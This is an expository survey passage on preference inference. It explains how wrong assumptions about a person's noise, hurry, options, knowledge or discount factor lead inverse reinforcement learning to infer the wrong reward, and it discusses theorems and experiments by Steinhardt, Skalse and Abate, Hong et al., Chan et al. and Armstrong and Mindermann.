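Steinhardt argues that a model can predict well and still have the wrong hidden values. The argument starts with a straight line fitted to data from a curve. The best line depends on which part of the curve the data come from, so there is no correct slope for the learner to find. Similarly, the estimated spill penalty in the cup example depends on the mix of detours. The problem with the line is not overfitting, in which a model too complex for its data mistakes noise for a pattern, because there is more than enough data.

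A person's preferences can have a true value even when the model of that person is wrong. Steinhardt calls it a "notational sleight of hand" to fit the model and treat its "utility" variable as what the person wants, because the label doesn't make the variable correspond to anything in the person.

He illustrates this with shoppers who prefer cold drinks on warm days, in a dataset that doesn't include the temperature. This can affect the model in several ways:

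- Something else in the data that happens to go with temperature can get the credit. If afternoons were warmer, the model might conclude that afternoon shoppers like cold drinks, and it would then be wrong about a January afternoon.
- The model can become less certain about what shoppers want, to cover the variation it can't explain.
- The model can move the utilities of hot and cold drinks closer together, so that random noise accounts for more of the choices.

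The last effect can make someone with firm preferences look nearly indifferent. Suppose a cold drink is better by 3 on warm days and worse by 2 on cool ones, and half the days are warm (our illustration). With beta = 1, the shopper buys it on 95% of warm days and 12% of cool days, or 54% overall. A model that omits the day's temperature infers that the cold drink is better by only 0.14, although the shopper had a clear preference every day.

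Hurry can shift the inferred goal in the cup example in the same way. Suppose a person has a spill penalty of 200, always faces the 6-second detour, and is in a hurry half the time. They take the detour 88% of the time when they have time to spare and 2% of the time when they don't, or 45% overall. A learner that assumes no hurry infers a spill penalty of about 145. If the person is always in a hurry in the mornings and the learner records the time of day, it can fit the data better with a penalty of 50 in the mornings and 200 in the evenings. These penalties predict both rates exactly, but they wrongly imply that spills matter a quarter as much in the morning. A robot with this reward function would be careless with cups every morning, even when there was no hurry.

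Roger Dearnaley objects, in a comment on Steinhardt's post, that a capable learner wouldn't be stuck with one kind of model. He argues that a system able to do real research would consider other hypotheses, notice that the data lie on a curve and stop fitting a line. This is a good answer when the model visibly fits the data poorly. But in the edge and hurried-mornings examples, the wrong model already fits, so the learner has no reason from the data to look for a better one. Jewson adds that misspecification can't be ruled out even for some very complex models.

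### What the person could do, knew and planned

Besides biases such as Alice's procrastination, Steinhardt and Evans list other facts about people that inverse reinforcement learning can get wrong, including which actions a person could take. If the learner wrongly believes that an action was available, it may infer that the person wanted to avoid it. For example, it may infer that someone who carries cups one at a time dislikes trays, when an injured wrist prevents them from carrying one.

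Sometimes it is even unclear what counts as an action. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the blow may not reveal anything about the pilot's values. Software that labels actions in videos has to either count the blow as an action or leave it out, and the learner can't check that choice because it never observes the mental process behind the blow.

The learner can also be wrong about what people know. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed concludes that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A learner that ignores forgetting may infer that someone who keeps forgetting passwords enjoys resetting them. Knowledge also changes over time, and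 *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling people's uncertainty or mistakes still assume that a person's policy stays fixed. Under that assumption, a learner may misread a novice who slows down after the first spill as caring more about spills than before, when the novice has only learned how to avoid them.

Plans can mislead a learner because their purpose may lie outside the recording. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but small errors elsewhere could easily bring its accuracy below 99%. A learner scored on predictions would then select the wrong explanation and predict that the person will continue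 the boring task even if a shortcut to the goal appears.

Careful people often guard against things that rarely happen. Someone who checks the stove every night may go for years without finding it on. The checks make sense because of the rare night when it is on, but a model in which the person likes looking at stoves predicts their behavior on the other nights just as well.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of people's behavior would reveal their goal, since people study differently for an exam than for fun. They find this reasonable but doubt that it always holds. As evidence, they note that language models of the time predicted text better when they treated it as a sequence of words than when they were built on grammatical trees, even though linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure. They suggest identifying the few predictions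 most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. For the person at the edge, that would mean giving extra weight to the steps beside the drop.

The kind of data also matters, and companies have more short records of many people than long records of one person. If a candidate gains two points between polls of different people, 2% of voters may have switched to that candidate, or 6% may have switched to them while 4% switched away. Similarly, in a thousand one-minute recordings of different people carrying cups, a fast one could come from someone who is always fast or from a careful person who was late that day. Following the same people for a month would help, although online records would still leave out most of what they do offline.

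### Checking the estimate in other settings

As a remedy, Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred value by whether it leads to accurate predictions in many counterfactual settings (situations that could have occurred but didn't), not just on the data the learner already has. The learner must then correctly infer any part of a person's preferences that would change what they do in one of those settings.

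For the hasty person at the edge, for example, a step beside the drop is as bad as 22.4 ordinary steps, counting care and the risk of falling, so they would walk up to 22 extra steps to avoid it. The learner assumes that k = 1 and L = 10, so it calculates a figure of 2.2 and predicts that they would walk at most 2 extra steps. Offering them a detour of ten extra steps would expose the error, because they would accept it and the learner predicts that they would refuse.

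The test works only if the trait affects the two choices differently. If hurry also makes the person mind every extra step ten times as much, they refuse any detour of more than 2 steps, as the learner predicted. A new setting has to change how much the trait matters, such as a free afternoon for the same person.

The main difficulty is getting the data. Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model for counterfactual accuracy, since we usually don't observe the counterfactuals. In a comment on the post, Ilya Shpitser of Johns Hopkins University says he doesn't see how counterfactuals get around misspecification at all. In his view, they are sometimes the thing we want to know, and getting the model right is then part of the problem. That is, predicting what happens in an unobserved setting requires a model, which may be wrong in the same way as the first. This criticism seems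 right when a model has to supply the counterfactuals, but it doesn't apply to observations of the person in a new setting.

Economists have long faced this shortage of data. Rawat and Rust describe research on Denmark's tax on new cars, which had been among the highest in the world and had varied little. Past data therefore could not directly show the effect of a cut, so the researchers estimated buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute the effect of a lower one. According to *Reinterpreting demand estimation* (2025), such models of demand assume, often without stating it, that the relationship between counterfactual outcomes is the same in every market. The paper calls this assumption strong but necessary for predictions about individual markets. Giving every demonstrator the same k is a similar assumption.

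Experiments can replace some of these assumptions, though Rawat and Rust call being able to run them a luxury. They are most practical in narrow tasks. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note that a robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Earlier theory had shown that a single environment leaves the reward ambiguous, and that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. The method Villin, Freihaut and colleagues propose chooses the environments that should reveal the most about the reward.

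In a test with 100 simulated mazes, one version of the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes where the goal couldn't be reached. The demonstrator wanders randomly in those mazes, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than another. A maze with an open path shows this less clearly.

These results come from the best case for the remedy, because the simulated demonstrators followed the behaviour model that the learner assumed, including its level of randomness. If the assumed randomness is wrong, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. Even with a perfect demonstrator, further demonstrations can't reduce the error from parts of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal. Changing the maze also doesn't change the person's traits, so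 someone who was rushed in every recording may be just as rushed in the next maze.

Sometimes the learner doesn't need the true reward. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. A robot that only has to reproduce a hasty person's care on an equally rushed day can use L = 10 without harm. That wrong estimate matters when the robot works under different conditions, and handling such conditions is usually the reason for inferring a goal.

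The remedy can also fail even with unlimited data. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or believes he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking makes accurate predictions across a wide range of counterfactual settings. Yet most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments, because they draw on knowledge of addiction that standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't include. Similarly, if someone rushes in every setting an experimenter can devise, accurate predictions of their behavior don't establish that they value rushing.

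## The size of the errors in theorems and experiments

Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so the practical question is whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right goal. Theorems show that in the worst case it does not, since even a tiny mistake about someone's impatience can reverse the learner's conclusion. Experiments have mostly found milder errors, and much of the difference is due to which goals the learner considers.

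### What it means to tolerate a mistake

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define robustness by comparing two behaviour models. The learner assumes model f, while the person actually follows model g. Each model turns a reward function into a policy. If the person's true reward function is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and settles on a reward function that explains this policy under its own model:

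$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The learner has unlimited data, so noise plays no part. Given some distance between reward functions, f is ε-robust to g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. This keeps the learner's answer within ε of the truth.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are also at most ε apart. The learner must be equally accurate when its model is right, which rules out cases where g happens to avoid the blind spots of f.
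3. The model f can produce every policy that g can, so the learner never sees behaviour it considers impossible.
4. The two models differ for at least one reward function, since otherwise there is no mistake to tolerate.

These conditions apply to every reward function under consideration. One bad pair breaks the guarantee, even if the learner would do well with almost any goal a person might have.

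### How far apart two goals are

Subtracting one reward function from another is a misleading way to measure how much they differ. Doubling every reward can change the numbers a lot without changing which policy is better, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but lead to opposite choices.

Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure called STARC, which standardises each reward function before comparing them. It treats two reward functions as equivalent if one turns into the other by moving reward between time steps so that the discounted totals cancel (potential shaping), or by moving it between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. From each group of equivalent functions, it takes the one with the smallest numbers, as measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. It then divides by that size and takes half the straight-line distance:

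$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert$$

where s(R) is the standardised version of R. The distance is 0 if both functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order.

For example, suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between three routes worth 0, 2 and 4 (our illustration). If the learner infers 10, 14 and 18, the distance is 0, because the learner has only doubled the values and added 10. If it swaps the two best routes and infers 0, 4 and 2, the distance is 0.5. If it infers 4, 2 and 0, the distance is 1.

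Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 between rewards as very large, roughly that between unrelated goals, though by their formula two standardised rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart. Still, a guarantee that only keeps errors below 0.5 is of little use if the robot may confuse its best route with its second best. The distance also limits how much the robot can lose by switching to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as its current one. The worst possible loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance, so it is small if and only if the distance is small.

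### Which mistakes the usual models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a blunter test that doesn't measure distance. They checked whether the inferred reward has exactly the same best policies as the true one, or exactly the same ranking of all policies. They applied this test to the three most common behaviour models. The optimal model assumes that people always choose a best action. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes. The maximum-causal-entropy model assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus, weighted by alpha, for keeping their choices random.

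| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong beta |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong alpha |

The Boltzmann model is therefore fairly robust to noise. Someone who takes the best route 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random doesn't fit the model, but the learner will still identify the best route. But if haste makes a person usually take the short route when the detour would serve their goal better, the best action is no longer the most common one, and the guarantee no longer holds.

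A wrong beta is harmless in this setting because beta appears in the model only as a multiplier of the reward. If the learner assumes a beta ten times too high, it infers rewards ten times too small, and the ranking stays the same. A wrong alpha is harmless for the same reason, since multiplying the reward and alpha by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged.

The 2024 paper also gives an exact condition for tolerating errors up to ε with the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models. Whatever the person's goal, they must behave exactly as the assumed type of person would with some goal at most ε away from it. A trait therefore causes only a small error if it affects behaviour as a small change of goal would. The hasty person at the edge in the previous section fails this test by a wide margin, because they behave exactly like an unhurried person who considers the fall a tenth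 as bad.

### A small mistake about impatience

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor can change the best policies, but they assumed that a small error would still give an inferred reward similar to the true one. Their 2024 theorem shows that this is not guaranteed. No model in a very broad class of behaviour models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, no matter how small the error is.

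A cup and a lid are enough to show why (our numbers, for an argument that Skalse and Abate make with three states). A person can carry a cup straight across the room, which is worth 0, or stop for a lid. Stopping costs 8, and arriving with the lid one step later is worth 10. The person's discount factor is 0.9, so the lid is better by

$$-8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 1$$

The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89. It can infer from the person's choices that the lid is better by 1, but not how that value divides between stopping and arriving. If a is the reward for stopping and b the reward for arriving with the lid, any pair with a + 0.89b = 1 fits the data perfectly.

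One such pair is a = −7.9 and b = 10, which is nearly right. Another is a = 882.1 and b = −990, a huge reward for stopping followed by a huge penalty for arriving. The learner can't choose between them, because both predict exactly the same behaviour under its model. But if a robot then plans with the correct discount factor of 0.9, the value of fetching the lid becomes

$$a + 0.9b = 1 + 0.01b$$

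This is 1.1 with the first pair, so the robot fetches the lid, and −8.9 with the second, so the robot leaves it behind. A smaller gap between the discount factors doesn't remove the problem, because a larger b can always make up for it.

In the general proof, a reward function and its exact opposite produce the same behaviour. They are a distance of 1 apart, so any answer the learner gives is at least 0.5 away from one of them. The proof holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next, provided that potential shaping doesn't change the model's predictions. The paper leaves open whether hyperbolic discounting has the same problem.

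The same thing happens if the learner is wrong about the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose it believes a route leads to a spill 5% of the time (our illustration). A penalty of 200 for a spill gives the route an average reward of −10, and so does a reward of 1,700 for a spill combined with a penalty of 100 for a clean crossing. If the true chance of a spill is 4%, the averages become −8 and −28, so another route worth −20 would be worse than this one under the first reward function and better under the second.

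These errors matter when the robot or its environment changes. A robot that planned with the learner's discount factor of 0.89 would still fetch the lid under either pair of rewards. With the second pair, it would choose wrongly if its designers corrected the discount factor but kept the reward function, or if arrival came three steps after the stop instead of one. With the longer delay, the person would leave the lid behind, because fetching it would be worth −0.7 to them, but the robot would value it at 184.

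The bad reward functions also look implausible, since no one would value stopping at a cupboard at 882 and arriving with a lid at −990. If the learner knows that every reward is between −20 and 20, the value of the lid at the correct discount factor must lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and the robot will fetch it. With that bound, only very weak preferences could be reversed. If the learner also knows that a spill is equally bad on every route, comparing routes can rule out the strange reward for spilling.

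Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. But it is hard to do this without excluding the person's true goal. For example, the learner's assumptions should still allow for someone who really does enjoy stopping at the cupboard.

### Weak preferences

Another theorem from 2024, by Skalse and Abate, concerns small errors in the observed behaviour itself, such as those from estimating a policy from a limited sample. A tiny error can reverse the inferred goal under any model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour.

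With beta = 1, someone who prefers the detour by 0.001 takes it 50.025% of the time, and someone who prefers the short route by 0.001 takes the detour 49.975% of the time (our illustration). They rank the routes in opposite order, but a very small mistake in the data would be enough to make one look like the other.

This seems harmless, since a person who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing when the robot picks the wrong route. The standardised distance, however, ignores how strong the preference is. Skalse and Abate agree that reward functions close to zero aren't worrying by themselves, but show that requiring a minimum size doesn't remove the problem. A reward function can be large because of rewards that cancel out between steps, while the part that affects choices is tiny. The learner would have to assume a minimum strength for that part, which may be reasonable for a person deciding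 whether to risk a dangerous fall, but less so for someone choosing between two mugs.

### When model error does limit reward error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It describes the goal by a set of parameters and measures the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. It measures the model error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one.

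In tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, a learner can infer a goal far from the person's true one even when its model of their behaviour is almost exactly right. For any recording, one can construct a hypothetical person for whom this happens. This person behaves as the learner's model predicts, except when pursuing one particular goal, far from the one the learner infers. When pursuing that goal, they are much more likely to choose actions in a tiny interval around each recorded action. The recording is therefore strong evidence for that goal, but the learner's model doesn't include these intervals, so the learner infers a different one. Narrowing the intervals brings the model closer to the person's behaviour without correcting the mistake.

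In one example, actions lie between 0 and 1, and the goal is a number that determines which end is better. The example multiplies the person's tendency to choose actions near 1 by a billion, but only when their goal is almost 0. After seeing action 1, the learner infers a goal near 1. According to the theorem, the squared error can exceed half of its largest possible value. This is slightly too strong, since an estimate in the middle of the range can't be that far from either end, but the error can still be very large.

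Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, which seems right. A driver strongly drawn to a wheel angle of 12.41 degrees is very unlikely to treat 12.42 degrees as an ordinary angle. The intervals are also so narrow that the person would almost never produce the recording.

Their positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards as the goal parameters change, with at least some minimum curvature c. The expected reward error then satisfies

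$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; D$$

where θ* is the true goal, θ̃ the inferred one, and D the model error at the true goal, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If the researchers halve the model error, they also halve the bound. Better models of people then give a better guarantee, which is what one would hope for.

The condition means that an action can't become less attractive and then more attractive again as a goal parameter increases. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues also give a simple counterexample in which nothing about the person is strange. In a three-by-three grid, going up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

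Even when the condition holds, the bound can be too loose to be useful. In the previous section's cup example, a hurried person has a true spill penalty of 200 and the learner infers 100. The model error at the true goal is about 1. Even if we tell the learner that the penalty is between 100 and 200, the bound allows an error of about 700 (our calculation), because the curvature is very small when a choice is almost certain.

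Hong and colleagues also bound the model error that results from a wrong discount factor. The error is at most proportional to the gap between the two discount factors, but the constant grows quickly when people care about the distant future. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, we calculate that the bound on the divergence is 500, which is too large to be reassuring in practice about a gap of 0.01.

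### Grids, landers and ten people

The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. Hong and colleagues first simulated people in three eight-by-four grids. Each simulated person could go past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. The learner had to infer the goal's reward, which was actually 3, from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time.

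Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too often. Others were impatient and stopped at the waypoint. The learner assumed that everyone knew the risk and had the correct discount factor of 0.98. In all three grids, small model errors led to small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the model error.

The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how much the engines would accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning the game.

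Finally, the researchers recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and trained one policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner started with a model of a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As the mixture approached that policy, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell without sudden jumps.

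This is useful evidence, partly because the researchers knew where the pad was and could check the answer. But it doesn't test individual traits, because combining ten people into one policy hides the difference between a careful player and a reckless one. The improved models also contained a growing share of the policy they were meant to predict, so the experiment tested one convenient path towards a perfect model, whereas a real attempt to model people better might correct the wrong errors first.

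The goal was also a single number in every experiment, so the experiments couldn't include the reward functions behind Skalse and Abate's theorem about impatience, which need at least two rewards that can offset each other. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real problems, and for not establishing how often strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, because it doesn't reliably show how differently two reward functions rank policies. Hong and colleagues concede that their condition could fail without anyone noticing, and that trusting the bound could then lead to very bad inferences.

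The two sets of results are compatible. The pessimistic theorems allow almost any reward function, including ones that no person has, while the experiments allow only a few dozen versions of one sensible goal. The range of goals a household robot has to consider would be somewhere in between. Its designers can rule out implausible rewards, such as 882 for opening a cupboard, but they can't represent everything a family cares about with something as simple as the position of a landing pad.

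The reassuring results concern *small* errors in the model. Treating a hurried person as unhurried can be a large error, and in the cup example ordinary hurry was enough to halve the inferred spill penalty. The worst-case theorems may therefore be too pessimistic about slightly wrong models, but the reassuring results provide little evidence about a learner that leaves out an important trait.

### Options the person never had

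Freedman and colleagues found a similar contrast between typical and average errors when the learner is wrong about the available options. They simulated demonstrators in four grids with lava and gave the learner an incorrect list of the routes each demonstrator could have taken. They measured how much reward this learner lost compared with one that had the correct list.

The mistakes fell into five classes of 24 cases each. The median loss was zero in every class, because the robot usually chose an equally good route despite its mistaken beliefs. In the worst class, however, the average loss was 2.059, and one case reached 24.7. Two closely related classes had average losses of 0.228 and −0.001.

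In the worst class, the learner's list includes a best route that the demonstrator can't take and leaves out some of the routes they can. The demonstrator may then choose the better of two bad routes, while the learner's list contains only that route and several good ones. The demonstrator appears to have deliberately picked the worst option, so the learner concludes that they prefer long routes through lava. This complete reversal can't happen if the learner's list includes everything the demonstrator could have done and the demonstrator had some worse option than the one they chose. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest making the list too long rather than too short.

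They also prove that mistakes about which options the person had can cancel out on average. This requires that the person would choose the same thing from the true list of options as from the assumed one, and that each mistake is as likely as the same mistake with the two lists swapped. Hurry is unlikely to meet the second requirement, since it removes slow options far more often than it adds them.

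### What a wrong beta costs

The theorem that a wrong beta is harmless assumes unlimited data and a learner that is free to rescale every reward. It therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, where setting beta too high could severely damage the inferred reward.

In our illustration, a person has beta = 0.1, a spill penalty of 200 and a cost of 1 per second. The learner assumes beta = 1. If it observes detours of several lengths and can adjust both costs, it infers a spill penalty of 20 and a cost of 0.1 per second. Both are ten times too small, but a spill is still as bad as 200 seconds of delay, so the robot makes the right choices. If the designer has fixed the cost at 1 per second and the learner sees only 6-second detours, it infers a spill penalty of 155.

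With little data, setting beta too high also makes the learner treat each slip as stronger evidence than it is, as the single crossing in the first section showed. When data from a steady demonstrator and an erratic one are pooled, no single rescaling can correct the learner's assumption about both.

### Biases that reveal more than good decisions

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that some biases make a demonstrator's goal easier to infer than perfect rationality would, provided that the learner models those biases correctly.

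In a driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in the lane whether or not they like high speeds, because that is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, while one who prefers to go slowly stays in the lane. An observer can therefore infer this preference only from the short-sighted driver's behaviour.

Noise can help for the same reason. If someone always takes the better route, their choice of a 6-second detour reveals only that their spill penalty is above 150. If they choose noisily with beta = 1, taking the detour 88% of the time reveals that the penalty is 200 (our illustration). Chan and colleagues prove that the Boltzmann model can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect rationality.

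The experiments used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. The learner had to identify the true rewards from 64 possibilities after seeing up to 30 actions by simulated people, who were impatient, optimistic, pessimistic or prone to misjudging their control over events, among other biases. For every type of bias except one, at least one strength of the bias led to better inference than rational behaviour did. The exception was based on prospect theory, in which people respond less and less to larger gains and losses and may weigh losses more heavily. A fairly strong form of optimism worked best. The comparison used the best setting of each bias, so it doesn't show how well inference would work with an average biased person. Many settings made inference worse, especially at the extremes.

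The researchers used simulated people because real people's reward functions are unknown. Asking people what they want may not reveal those functions, since their answers may be biased too.

The benefit depends on the learner having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated people with systematic biases as merely noisy, the learner could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. They score the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal, so lower scores are better. With 64 equally likely goals, guessing scores 4.2, while a learner that becomes confidently wrong and gives the true goal a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9 (our arithmetic).

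A learner that modeled the person with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that treated the person as noisily rational. In those tests, though, the researchers specified the type of bias for the learner.

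## Why behaviour alone does not separate a person's goal from their traits

A learner that doesn't know a person's traits can try to infer both the traits and the goal from the person's behaviour. Sometimes more varied observations are enough to do this. But two people with different goals and different traits can also behave identically in every situation, and then the learner can't distinguish them by observing more behaviour.

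### What a second detour reveals

In the cup example, the log-odds of taking a detour of d seconds are beta(0.04L − d), where L is the penalty for a spill and each second carries a penalty of 1. Suppose a person takes a 6-second detour 55% of the time. An erratic person who minds spills a lot, with beta = 0.1 and L = 200, would do that. So would a steadier person who minds them less, with beta = 1 and L = 155 (our illustration, like the other cup figures in this section). Many other combinations fit equally well, because a single rate can't determine two unknowns.

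A 4-second detour distinguishes these two people, because the erratic one takes it 60% of the time and the steadier one 90%. The log-odds of taking the detour fall in a straight line as it gets longer. The steepness of that line is beta, and the line reaches zero at 0.04L seconds, where the person is indifferent. Data from two detour lengths are therefore enough to find both beta and L, provided there are plenty of crossings and the formula is correct.

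### What no detour reveals

Now let each second cost h, which is larger for someone in a hurry. The log-odds become

$$\beta\,(0.04L - h\,d) = 0.04\,(\beta L) - (\beta h)\,d$$

The learner can recover only the products beta times L and beta times h, however many detours it observes. Dividing the first by the second gives L/h, the number of seconds the person would give up to avoid a spill that was otherwise certain. The separate values of L and h remain unknown, so the learner cannot tell whether the person values the cup highly or values time little.

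For example, a hurried person with beta = 1, L = 200 and h = 2 has log-odds of 8 − 2d. A steadier, unhurried person with beta = 2, L = 100 and h = 1 has the same log-odds. Both take a 2-second detour 98% of the time and a 6-second detour 2% of the time. But if a robot carries their cups on a quiet afternoon, when h is 1 for both, it should accept detours of up to 8 seconds for the first person and only up to 4 seconds for the second. Observing detours that reduce the risk of a spill by different amounts wouldn't distinguish the two people, because their choices depend only on beta × L and beta × h, which are the same for both.

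If the learner knew beta, it could calculate L and h. Engineers often fix beta at 1, which gives definite values for L and h, but those values are only as accurate as that assumption. Without that assumption, the learner has to get the missing scale from evidence other than these choices, such as how long the person takes to decide.

Watching one person on a quiet day and a busy day helps less than it seems to. Suppose beta times L stays at 200 while beta times h rises from 1 to 2. The natural explanation is that the person was in a hurry on the busy day. But the person may have cared about time equally on both days, and on the busy day cared half as much about spills and chose twice as steadily. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. Most of us would reject the second based on a sensible judgement about people, because it needs two changes that happen to cancel out.

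### Any goal can explain any behaviour

So far the learner has at least known the formula that connects goals to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without one. They describe a person as a planner p applied to a reward function R. The planner includes all the person's biases and limits, and it turns the reward function into a policy:

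$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume that the learner already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so it can predict everything the person will do. The learner only has to work out which planner and which reward function produced π.

In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Their proof, which they call trivial, pairs any reward function R with a planner that ignores R and always produces the policy π. This planner fits the data, so the data can't rule out R. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function.

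As the first section described, a Bayesian learner can average over an unknown trait, weighting each value by how common it is. Here the unknown trait is the whole planner, so someone must supply a probability for every possible planner before the average is defined. The observed behaviour can't provide those probabilities, because incompatible explanations predict it equally well.

A robot that acts on the wrong reward function can earn less reward than the best policy for the person's true reward function, and this shortfall is called its regret. Armstrong and Mindermann restate an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the robot does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

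The half comes from comparing a reward function with its opposite. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap M between its best and worst policies. If the robot's policy falls x short of the best, it is M − x above the worst. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best, so the robot's regret is M − x. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. If there are two routes and the robot has no idea which one the person prefers, it can keep its regret to exactly half by tossing a coin.

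This is a worst case that behaviour alone can't rule out, though a robot may do better with a typical person.

### Why simple explanations do not help

A planner that ignores the goal seems contrived, so one might expect a preference for simple explanations to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that it doesn't. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Here are five explanations of the same person carrying cups, with what a robot would do if it maximised each reward function:

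| Planner | Reward function | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the goal, with human biases | Penalties for spills and delay | Carries the cup sensibly |
| Ignores the goal | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Copies the person, including mistakes |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Avoids doing what the person does |
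| Pursues the opposite of the goal, with human biases | Rewards for spills and delay | Spills the cup, slowly |

The three explanations in the middle are close to the simplest possible. If a planner and reward function fit the person's behaviour, a short program can produce that behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the middle three takes only a few more lines than a program for the behaviour. For instance, a program can reward whatever the person does by predicting the person's action and checking whether the robot's action matches it.

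The last explanation is about as complex as the sensible one, because it differs only by two changes of sign, one in the planner and one in the reward function, and "minimise" is as easy to program as "maximise".

The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the middle three because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the behaviour doesn't contain this information. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay. The effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to give the size of each effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

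A preference for simplicity makes things worse if the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour needs a longer program than the one in which the person never makes a mistake. A standard form of this preference halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit in its program. If the sensible explanation needs 100 more bits (our illustration), it starts out about 10^30 times less likely. Observing more of the person's behaviour doesn't change these odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

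The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex is a conjecture. In the published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer questioned this assumption in the submitted version but found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing. The reviewer also wanted a limit on how many extra lines count as "a few". That is a fair request, because if the number is large, a great many explanations are close to the simplest. Another reviewer objected that the paper included no experiments with people. Experiments wouldn't affect the paper's theorem, but they could show whether people's judgements of rationality are as hard to describe as conjectured.

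Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the planner that ignores the goal, since it is paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Penalising only complicated planners favours the reward function that gives high reward to everything the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising slow programs, and find that suitably written versions of the bad explanations still score well.

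Explanations of a person that predict the same behaviour aren't interchangeable, because a robot that acts on the person's behalf discards the planner and keeps only the reward function. Scientists also have to choose between theories with identical predictions, but this rarely causes them trouble. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of invisible angels who push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use the angel theory to launch a satellite.

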